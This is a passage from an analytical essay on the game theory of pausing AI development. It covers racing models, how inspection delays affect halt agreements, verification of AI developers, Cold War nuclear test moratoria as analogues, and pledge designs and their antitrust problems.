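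All these models depend on the two sides seeing the danger in roughly the same way. Suppose one of Fudenberg and Koh's firms puts the hazard at 0.03 and the other at 0.01. The second firm would rather race even if its rival promised to pace, so pacing ends as soon as they are level. Real estimates differ by far more. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for catastrophe, and a forecaster who puts the risk at 75 per cent in a rapid takeoff with almost no safety effort. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk from 75 to 25 per cent, a common rule still cuts it to about 4 per cent, but the gain from cooperating shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

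Disagreement about who is dangerous is a bigger problem. Tan considers a state that thinks its own deployment has an 80 per cent chance of going well but its rival's has less. If it gives the rival 70 per cent and a disaster would mean a loss of 100, deploying first is worth an extra 10 because it keeps the rival from deploying. That covers the whole cost of 10 in the earlier example, so the state would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. Here a worse disaster gives the state more reason to race. Tan observes that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk have each justified racing in roughly this way.

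More developers generally make matters worse. Gan adds labs while holding the total hazard at any common pace constant:

| Racing labs | Research share | Length of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar pattern when firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off. The one encouraging result is in *Racing to Ruin*, whose argument for stopping extends to any number of firms. Each firm can stop because it knows the remaining firms will see this and stop too. But this works only if every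 firm sees every stop immediately.

The basic pacing model is also one in which each firm always knows exactly how capable its rival is, whereas real developers keep their strongest AI models private for months.

Finally, the models assume that nobody profits from a disaster, which is reasonable for extinction but not for smaller accidents. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) instead describes a race game in which each company's unsafe choices add to its own risk, and a setback wipes out only that company's winnings. A developer in such a race has no reason to fear its rival's carelessness, and might welcome an accident that sent it the rival's customers. That prospect would give it a reason to stay in the race and wait for the rival to fail.

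## How the time needed to confirm a halt decides whether it holds

Real developers and governments would depend on inspectors to tell them what a rival was doing, and inspections take time and cost money. The speed of inspections determines the confirmation lag after one side halts. It also matters after both have halted, because each side then needs to detect a *breakout*, a secret resumption of development, while it can still respond. The time available to detect a breakout is the *response window*.

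### What inspectors could watch

Training the strongest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary in favour of a slowdown, proposes requiring chipmakers to hand over their production and sales records. Inspectors would compare the records with the computing power each country declares, and use satellite images and electricity data to look for hidden data centres. American and Chinese inspectors would also work inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of computer use.

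An agreement would need both chip records and inspectors inside companies, because chip records show what a country could train but not what it is training, and inspectors see only the sites they know about. The commentary argues that training runs would be extremely difficult to hide, but it doesn't estimate how long inspectors would take to find a secret one.

Much less than this exists in December 2026. Amodei's September essay called evaluators inside companies "the key step for *verifiability*". On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Three weeks is quick,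 but Anthropic had invited the team in, and a developer that was hiding something would take longer to inspect. Even with this access, researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. The level of access matters because evaluators have often seen only a finished model, shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Tests of a finished model would also be a poor check on a halt, since a developer could break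 its promise long before it had anything to release.

Governments are further behind. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

### When news of a halt travels slowly

In the simplest version of the model in *Racing to Ruin*, each firm sees immediately when the other stops for good. Fudenberg and Koh also work out what happens when the news arrives after a random delay. Until the news arrives, the rival keeps developing, which reduces the profits of the firm that stopped and leaves it exposed to the danger.

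If the delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first against a rival that races until it hears the news. Both can then race until disaster strikes. When the hazard λ is constant and above α, this happens if the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β) / (r × α).

As before, α (0.08) and β (0.03) are the effects on a firm's profit of its own progress and its rival's, and r (0.10) is the discount rate. With these values and a hazard of 0.10 a year, the limit on confirmation time is 6.25 years. If each firm knows that the other is rational, confirmation that takes months is easily fast enough.

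A shorter delay still produces a war of attrition. As in the simpler attrition model, the prize for stopping second shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay, but the loss from another month of joint racing does not. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, stopping second is worth about as much as a firm would lose if both raced on for the average length of the delay, so it makes no sense for a firm to hold out much longer than that.

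The results are much worse if a firm suspects that its rival would never stop, whatever the rival saw. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the numbers above. The second column gives the confidence in its rival that a firm needs before it will halt first. The third gives the confidence it needs, when both have agreed to halt on the same date, to do so instead of racing on until it sees that its rival has halted.

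| Average time to notice a halt | Confidence needed to halt first | Confidence needed to halt on the agreed date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 79% | 81% |
| 2 years | 60% | 88% |
| 1 year | 50% | 93% |
| 6 months | 46% | 96% |
| 1 month | 42% | 99% |

Faster confirmation makes halting first safer, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting to check whether its rival has halted. If checking takes only a month, a firm will keep to the agreed date only if it is almost certain that its rival will too. Quick inspection can therefore tempt firms that pledged to halt simultaneously to wait for each other instead, and if both do, neither halts.

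Fudenberg and Koh call transparency "double-edged" for this reason. In their own example, which has a much higher hazard, a firm gives its rival only an 8 per cent chance of being willing to stop. If the unit of time is a year, halting on an agreed date can work when news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, and halting first is worthwhile when it takes less than about 7 months. When news takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.

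The second column also shows that faster confirmation does little to overcome distrust. Cutting the delay from a year to a month lowers the confidence needed from 50 to 42 per cent, and instant news would lower it only to 41. A firm deciding whether to halt first needs to know whether its rival will follow, which inspectors can't report until it has happened. The model treats a halt as permanent, so the figures would probably be lower for developers that could resume work if nobody followed them.

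### Progress hidden inside a company

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* lets firms slow down and speed up again, so the worry there is that a firm will speed up in secret. In one extension, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm keeps a new model internal for a fixed time before releasing it. Until release, the firm's rival can't see the model, and the model neither earns profits nor creates danger.

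A firm that had promised to keep pace with safety could race during this hidden period. If safety advances at half of full speed, a year of secrecy gives the firm a lead of half a year's full-speed work. The firm keeps that lead even if its rival starts racing as soon as the rival finds out. Whether this lead is enough to tempt the firm to break the agreement depends on the hazard. The table uses the same profit and discount rates as before, with a constant hazard once capability exceeds the safety threshold.

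| Hazard per year | Longest hidden period at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.025 or less | None |
| 0.0255 | 5 months |
| 0.026 | 11 months |
| 0.03 | 5.2 years |
| 0.04 or more | Any length |

In this example, a secret period as long as Anthropic's four-month delay of Mythos would prevent pacing only if the hazard were barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. But nobody can measure the hazard to a tenth of a percentage point, so two developers could not be sure the hazard was safely above that level. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR could shorten or eliminate this period by tracking unreleased models.

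The assumption that unreleased models are harmless probably understates the risk of secrecy. Apollo Research warns that some of the most serious risks of losing control may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release.

### An agreement with a closing date

Those models take the speed of detection as given. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes that governments can buy faster detection and asks how long they would be willing to pay for it.

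Two countries consider a 36-month pause. The follower is six months behind, and 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. Once the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months rather than six to catch up. If the leader halted first, it would therefore have up to a year to see whether the follower was halting too before losing its lead.

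Each country faces four possible payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 |
| Both keep the pause | 2.5 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

The first number in each calculation is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The second is the value of avoiding it, which is 1 for survival plus up to 4 for strategic control. A country gets all the control if its breakout succeeds, and half if both pause or both race. The last number is the cost of developing AI or pausing. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so without inspection both countries race.

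Now suppose that inspectors would find a breakout at an average rate of m per month. If they find it within the response window, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. Breaking out is not worth the gamble if the chance of discovery is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32 per cent.

If inspectors find breakouts at an average rate of m per month, the chance of discovery within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383/w. For a 12-month window, that is only 0.032 per month, a rate at which inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breakout. Slow inspection can still deter cheating because discovery only has to be likely enough to make cheating not worth the risk.

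Inspections at monitoring level m cost each country 27m, and the pause is worth 1.5 more to it than a race, so it will accept an m of at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. Deterrence requires this much monitoring when the response window is 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the *critical window*. If the window is shorter, the countries would rather race than pay for enough inspection.

Deterring a rival takes much less monitoring than being confident of catching it. At the minimum monitoring needed to deter a rival, a breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that insisted on a 90 per cent chance of catching a breakout within 12 months would need six times as much monitoring. This would cost the government 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. A pledge that demands "strong evidence" could therefore rule out an agreement that less monitoring would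 have made stable.

### Why the window shrinks

During the pause neither country's models improve, so the visible gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A country that broke out later would have more chips and would close the same gap sooner.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings per month needed | Value of the pause after inspection costs |
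|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would refuse to pay. The catch-up time becomes shorter than the critical window at month 18.9, about halfway through the planned pause.

If inspection cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and the agreement would hold to month 31.8, after which a breakout would no longer have time to succeed before the scheduled restart. If inspection cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. Slow reactions would also shorten the agreement. If a country needed two months to restart its own programme after discovering a breakout, the agreement would hold only to month 10.9. The effect would be the same if chips doubled every three months instead of six. Freezing each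 side's stock of chips would remove this time limit.

These dates are not forecasts. Gan writes that no evidence guided the values placed on survival and control, and the inspection cost is also illustrative. The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, but in practice one could restart a race. Its more reliable lesson is that a steady gap in capability is a poor guide to how much time is left to respond.

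Gan also has to assume that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that broke out on the first day would pass the leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A breakout is therefore worth fearing only if the follower could use a temporary lead for something important, such as fighting a war.

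### Close rivals and empty threats

An agreement is harder to sustain between close rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, more than either country would pay for. Halving the cost of inspection would let the agreement start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

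If the two countries are equally capable, a country that breaks the agreement takes the lead at once, and no amount of inspection gives the other time to respond first. An agreement can therefore work only if a small lead is not decisive. The table shows how large a lead the cheating country would need for a decisive advantage, measured in months of full-speed progress from the start of the race.

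| Lead that would be decisive | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Never starts |
| 9 months | Month 5.7 |
| 12 months | Month 12.4 |
| 18 months | Month 22.8 |

Deterrence also requires a believable threat to restart. In the main example, a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting, so it will restart. But that example uses a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe in a race, while the scenario that supplies the model's speeds uses 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, racing would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2, and waiting would be worth at least 0. The leader would rather let the follower pull ahead, and since the follower knows this, no inspection can deter it.

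Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly. Under the scenario's risks, the threat to resume racing becomes believable after 6.1 months, and inspection becomes too expensive after 10.4 months. The agreement is therefore stable only between those dates, and something other than the fear of a renewed race would have to keep the countries in it for the first six months. If the risk of racing at full speed were much lower, at 25 per cent, the threat would be believable from the start, but the pause would be worth so little that the countries would stop paying for inspection almost immediately.

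### When inspection is itself a danger

Gan counts only the resources that inspection uses up, but also summarises a 2020 argument by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to show compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a new model may also learn how the company trains its models and where its defences are weak.

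The security a country loses by letting inspectors in could shorten an agreement considerably. Suppose each country loses 0.5, in the units of Gan's example. The gain left to cover monitoring falls from 1.5 to 1.0, and the critical window rises from 6.89 to 10.3 months. The agreement would then hold for about six months instead of 19.

Anthropic says it can't publish some commercially sensitive information, "like compute or training information". A rival would want that information to confirm a halt. When METR published its assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

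This arrangement is one answer to the objection, since an evaluator can see a company's secrets and share only its own conclusions. But a rival then has to trust the evaluator. An American nonprofit might satisfy two American companies, but the Chinese government would probably want its own inspectors.

AI Frontiers replies that inspection would reveal little that rivals can't already get. Employees change jobs and publish research, foreign governments can bribe or coerce insiders, and hackers can steal files. This is partly convincing, but stolen files are a poor substitute for permanent access to a company's work logs. If secrets leak that easily, a follower that broke out could also catch up sooner, shortening the response window. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's ideas spread lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

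Technology might eventually allow checks that reveal less. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the newsletter amodo, argues that verification tools could let the two countries pace AI without naive trust. AI Frontiers accepts that tools that protect secrets are not yet robust against a determined state, so it prefers human inspectors. It notes that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But counting warheads reveals much less about how to build a warhead than a developer's work logs would reveal about how to train a model.

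How much inspectors must see also depends on what the agreement forbids. A halt lets developers keep selling their existing models, so activity at a data centre doesn't show that a developer has broken the agreement. Inspectors would have to look inside to tell whether the data centre was serving customers or training a new model. AI Frontiers suggests converting some data centres so that they can run models but not carry out the main stage of training. Inspectors could then check the equipment at those sites and would have less need to read developers' research.

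## Nuclear test halts that depended on the other side

Since 1958, nuclear powers have been making their test halts conditional on whether other nuclear powers test. A test halt resembles a halt in AI development because it delays new weapon designs but lets a country keep the weapons it has. Four episodes make up most of the record.

| | 1958–61 | 1985–87 | 1991–92 | 1996 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
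| First to stop | Soviet Union, then a shared start date | Soviet Union | Soviet Union | Nobody: it binds all members together |
| Condition | The other side doesn't test | The US joins | None for the Soviet halt; US law had an exit | All 44 named states ratify |
| Checking | From a distance; inspection in dispute | Soviet offer of inspection if the US joined | From a distance | Global sensors; inspections only once in force |
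| Beforehand | Both sides crowded in tests | No shared deadline | No Soviet test for about a year | France and China held final tests |
| Outcome | Soviet Union resumed | Soviet Union resumed | Both halts lasted | Not in force, but widely observed |

### The rush of 1958 and the breakout of 1961

On 31 March 1958, days after finishing its largest test series so far, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev*, objected that the promise came in bold headlines, with a condition "in small type" that the Soviet Union might test again if the United States carried out its long-announced test series. The Americans went ahead, and by the autumn the Soviet Union was testing again.

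The Soviet announcement still put the United States under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The two governments agreed to let scientists study whether secret tests could be detected. According to *Populo Volume 2 Issue 2*, a student journal, the scientists proposed a worldwide network of 180 control posts in August, which they thought would detect any explosion above 5 kilotons. The next day Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed. Talks opened on 31 October, which gave both sides a shared date for stopping.

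The two governments halted testing because their scientists agreed that compliance could be checked. None of the 180 monitoring posts had been built, and neither government waited for inspectors to confirm anything. If each had insisted on a working network first, the halt might never have begun.

The shared date also gave both sides a reason to hurry. These are the yearly test counts of the Arms Control Association, an American nonprofit:

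| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 18 | 6 |
| 1956 | 18 | 9 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |

Each country carried out more tests in 1958 than in the previous three years together. Some of that increase was unrelated to the halt, because the United States had planned its Pacific series, including 22 tests at Eniwetok Atoll between May and July, before Eisenhower made his offer. The autumn tests are more clearly linked to the halt. The United States normally alternated between its Pacific and Nevada sites from year to year, but on 12 September it began a second series of the year, in Nevada, to finish as much of its programme as possible before the deadline. It set off at least 13 devices there in the last fifteen days of October. The Soviet Union tested after the deadline, on 1 and 3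 November, and Eisenhower protested in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958).

This fits the theory of early rushes, though the two countries behaved more like the landowners who felled trees before a restriction than like firms racing for a single prize. A test was useful to the country that conducted it whether or not its rival had tested first.

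American planners had also wanted to finish their programme before they stopped. In papers published by the State Department, a working group called a halt before the end of the Pacific series "undesirable and practically not feasible". It expected the United States to have tested warhead designs in every weight class from 100 to 20,000 pounds by the end of 1958. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records the objection that a nine-month halt would look like a wait for the next test series.

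The American pledge expired at the end of 1959, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested for another 20 months, even though France, which had made no pledge, tested three times in 1960. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) complained that Soviet experts would not seriously consider how well seismic instruments could detect underground tests. Inspection remained the obstacle to a treaty. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would discover how far it had exaggerated its numbers of deliverable weapons.

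In September 1961, weeks after work began on the Berlin Wall, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. It carried out 59 tests in four months, including one estimated at 50 megatons. The United States tested underground within two weeks but carried out only 10 tests by the end of the year, and its large Pacific series did not start until April 1962. The world knew about the Soviet tests at once, but the United States still needed more than seven months to respond in full, because a fast response also requires a country to keep its own programme ready to restart.

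### The same first move, with different replies

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, stopped nuclear testing in August 1985, on the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and urged the United States to join him. In December he told President Reagan that American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to settle questions about cheating if the United States also stopped testing. Time called the proposal deliberately vague, but it was a change for the Soviet Union, which had refused such visits for 25 years. Reagan suggested that experts meet to discuss verification, but he did not stop testing.

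Gorbachev then promised not to test "until the U.S.A. carries out its first nuclear explosion", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban*. The White House replied that it would need to test again soon. American tests continued throughout 1986, which freed Gorbachev from his promise, but in August he extended the halt to 1 January 1987. A Soviet document from December 1986, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, recommended resuming after the first American test of the new year. The Soviet Union did so on 26 February 1987, after halting alone for nearly 19 months.

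The Reagan administration kept improving its weapons while its rival had halted testing. It evidently did not think it was losing anything by waiting, so this was not a war of attrition. In the payoff tables' terms, the administration preferred running alone to halting together, so a rival's halt gave it no reason to follow.

Better verification would probably not have changed this. Matlock (1986) wrote in *Note From Jack Matlock of the National Security Council Staff* that if Moscow wanted to end testing, it would "work with us to improve verification procedures". But a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists shows that the White House had also made a full ban conditional on deep weapons cuts and other confidence-building measures, so meeting the demand for verification would not have been enough.

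American analysts had reasons to distrust the offer. FBIS (1986), a US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, judged that Gorbachev had aimed the August extension mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. *Nuclear explosions*, by Fieldhouse and Norris, describes how the halt put real pressure on Washington. Even so, 19 months without tests was a large sacrifice to make for publicity, since Gorbachev himself argued that nobody could improve nuclear weapons without testing them.

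The Soviet Union stopped testing again in October 1991. France followed in April 1992 and the United States that October, according to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. The Soviet Union had stopped first both times, and the United States followed only the second time, within a year.

The order of moves can't explain the difference. By October 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and an American halt risked much less. Another difference is that Congress mandated the halt, as InDepthNews notes. The law allowed a few more tests until September 1996 and none after that unless another country tested. The Soviet Union had not tested since 1990, so it gave up little by declaring a halt. Nothing here suggests that either side was waiting for the other to stop first, or that they rushed to test before stopping. The closest model is the assurance game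 played in turns.

### Nine missing ratifications

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 replaced these separate promises with one text that bans all nuclear explosions. The Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) reports that France and China said they needed final tests before the treaty. Both last tested in 1996, repeating the rush of 1958 on a smaller scale.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) enters into force only after all 44 states listed in an annex ratify it. *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026), from the treaty's preparatory organisation, CTBTO, reports 188 signatures and 179 ratifications as of July 2026. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification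 in 2023.

Requiring unanimity protects each member from being bound while a rival stays free, but it lets any one of the 44 block the treaty. If each of the nine had a 90 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance of all nine ratifying would be only 39 per cent.

The long delay in ratification looks like a war of attrition in which the holdouts lose almost nothing by waiting. They already benefit from other countries' restraint and from the treaty's sensors, so they are under little pressure to ratify. Russia has even withdrawn its ratification. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, reports that Russian officials justified this as a way to "maintain parity" with the United States, which had never ratified. Rusten recommends that the United States and China ratify in the same period, so that neither has to go first.

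But the American refusal to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty began with objections to the treaty itself, not with a wait for another country. When the Senate rejected it in 1999, Republican opponents argued that it would hold back the modernisation of American weapons and that adversaries could cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The first objection would stand even if China ratified, so attrition describes Russia's position better than America's.

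### Promising to test second

Nuclear tests have become rare even though the treaty has not taken effect. None of the five long-standing nuclear powers has openly tested since 1996. India and Pakistan, which never signed, tested in May 1998, Pakistan about two weeks after India. Only North Korea has tested since then, most recently in 2017.

In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon said the tests would not include nuclear explosions. Within a week President Putin asked officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests. *Putin Orders Preparations for Possible Nuclear Tests in Response to Trump* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reported that Russia might prepare to resume testing if the United States tested first. China said it would continue its halt. That autumn the United States voted for the first time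 against the yearly UN resolution supporting the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which passed 168 to 1.

None of this had led to an American test by late September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Two months later, Bolt (2026) reported in *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear Weapons Again* that Luckey, a defence entrepreneur, was still calling for one.

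A promise to test only if a rival does is the reverse of a sequential pledge, in which each side halts only after the other has. Both leave each side waiting for the other to act first. Because the nuclear powers have already stopped testing, that waiting keeps their halt in place, whereas it would stop an AI halt from starting. Chatham House's *Russia and the US put nuclear testing back on the table* (2025) adds that the United States has the least to gain from resuming tests, because it already holds the largest archive of test data. Rusten thinks China would gain the most but is very unlikely to test first.

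This arrangement can fail if one side wrongly believes that another has already tested a weapon. In February 2026 American officials accused China of secretly setting off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and muffling it to hide it from seismic instruments. China called this a lie. The treaty organisation's sensors had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the equivalent of about 500 tonnes of TNT, the smallest explosion the sensors can reliably identify. One expert quoted in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) took the claim seriously because of long-running activity at China's test site. Inspectors might have settled the matter, but they cannot visit until the treaty is in force. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, doubts that anyone can now resolve the dispute objectively.

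Even efforts to improve detection can arouse suspicion. In September 2026 the NNSA, the agency that looks after American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to learn how to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Russia had questioned earlier experiments of this kind. The United States has since sought reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). Such visits would not require the test-ban treaty to be in force.

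### Fallout, finished programmes and domestic politics

Timing is only one explanation for these halts. Public alarm about radioactive fallout gave governments a reason to stop testing in the 1950s, whatever their rivals did. It also helps explain the 1963 treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal. The United States then carried out 45 tests in 1964, more than in 1957, so fallout seems to have influenced where governments tested more than whether they did. It doesn't explain the halts of 1985 and 1991 well, because American and Soviet tests were already underground by then. A competing explanation for the treaty's exemption is that governments found underground tests the hardest to verify from a distance.

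The two countries had finished a series of tests, which explains well why the 1958 halt began when it did. It explains less about the whole episode, because they found reasons for 244 more tests in 1961 and 1962. The same explanation may be stronger for the present halt. American officials have certified every year since 1996 that they have no technical need to test, because computer simulation and experiments without nuclear explosions are sufficient.

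Domestic politics explains the American decisions of 1992 and 1999 better than any timing model. The models are best at explaining why both sides hurried in the autumn of 1958 and why nobody wants to be the first to resume testing now. They do little to explain why a government wants a halt, which seems to have mattered most in 1985 and 1991.

### How far the comparison reaches

Four episodes involving mostly the same governments are a small sample, and each government had learned from the earlier episodes. An AI halt would also be harder, partly because a training run produces nothing like the ground shaking from a large nuclear explosion, which distant instruments record within minutes. AI developers would probably face something closer to the dispute over 2020 than to the open Soviet resumption of testing in 1961.

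Test halts also did not disrupt a commercial market, because governments paid for the tests and no laboratory lost customers to a foreign competitor by stopping. Weapons scientists could continue much of their work by other means, whereas a halt in AI development would stop the work that developers rely on to keep customers and investors.

AI developers would have a stronger reason to stop together than the nuclear powers had in 1958 if they come to believe that a rival's next model could accidentally destroy both countries. Nuclear tests spread fallout, but a rival's next test did not carry that risk.

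## Pledge designs meant to end the waiting

In 1958, a shared stopping date got the nuclear powers to halt testing, but it also gave them a reason to rush tests beforehand. A design for an AI halt has to remove the advantage of halting second without causing a similar rush. It also has to be acceptable to everyone who can block it. The table compares the main proposals.

| Design | Does halting second still pay? | Does it invite a rush beforehand? | Who can block it? |
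|---|---|---|---|
| Halt triggered by a shared auditor | Not among members | Yes | Any leading developer that stays out |
| Pledge that begins after enough signatures | Not if every signature is needed | Yes, as the last signatures approach | Any developer whose signature is needed |
| First halt with an expiry date | Yes, until it expires | Little, but rivals can run on while it lasts | Nobody can block the first halt; a close rival can refuse to match it |
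| Small reciprocal steps | Yes, but the gain is small | Little | Either side, at any step |
| Law binding all domestic developers | Not at home | Yes, while the law is pending | Congress or the president |

### One auditor for every developer

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose that when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause certain research, and other developers, once notified, should pause related work. All of them would then study the capability, put safeguards in place and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. In the scheme's four versions, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, let a single auditor test all their models, or are required by law to pause.

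In the voluntary version, the developer that finds the danger halts first, and its rivals gain ground until they follow. A shared auditor prevents this because all members stop on the same day when it finds a danger. Members also no longer have to guess what a rival's executives would accept as "strong evidence", because the auditor decides.

Developers still have a reason to rush under this scheme, because the one whose model first fails the tests is probably ahead, and the halt preserves its lead. A company that expects a halt within the year therefore gains by finishing a stronger model before then. The gain would be smaller if followers could keep working until they caught up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, but here the followers pause too.

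A shared trigger also lets one false alarm halt every member. If the auditor runs 20 tests a year across all the members, and each has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one needless halt in any year is one in three. A company that had been through one or two of these halts might leave the pledge.

### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

A pledge can also take effect automatically once enough developers have signed it. Signatories aren't bound until then, so no developer has to halt alone. The chance that the pledge takes effect depends heavily on how many signatures it requires. In the table, each of five developers independently has an 80 per cent chance of signing.

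| Signatures needed | Chance that enough developers sign | Developers that could stay outside |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | None |
| 4 | 74% | 1 |
| 3 | 94% | 2 |

If all five developers must sign, none gains by holding back, because its refusal would cancel the halt. But any one can block the halt, as nine states are still blocking the test-ban treaty. If four signatures are enough, each developer may hope that the other four will sign and leave it free to continue alone. That is a war of attrition over who stays out, and it would make the 74 per cent far too optimistic. A better rule might require signatures only from the few developers close enough to spoil a halt.

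If a pledge takes effect only once everyone has signed, the last party to sign decides when the halt begins and can finish a training run first. France and China similarly held final nuclear tests before the 1996 test ban treaty. The pledge could discourage a last-minute training run by also covering any model finished after it opened for signature. American landowners who felled their pines early to avoid legal restrictions would have had less reason to do so if the law had also counted recent felling.

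A third party could keep the signatures secret until enough developers had signed. In Abreu and Gul's bargaining model, the side that reveals its flexibility ends up conceding. Secrecy would let a developer pledge its willingness to halt without revealing it to a stubborn rival.

### When agreeing to slow down may be illegal

An auditor's trigger and a signed pledge are both agreements between competitors to hold back a product, which American antitrust law exists to prevent. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reported in September 2026 that competition lawyers in the United States feared a joint slowdown could be illegal. A lawsuit reported two days later accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) of coordinating to slow development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI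 and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an exemption from competition law (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Outside the government, Hanley and Rao call the request "a ruse" (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026). Olson thinks distrust of the industry, and of safety advocates who come from inside it, is the critical barrier to a pause (*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, 2026).

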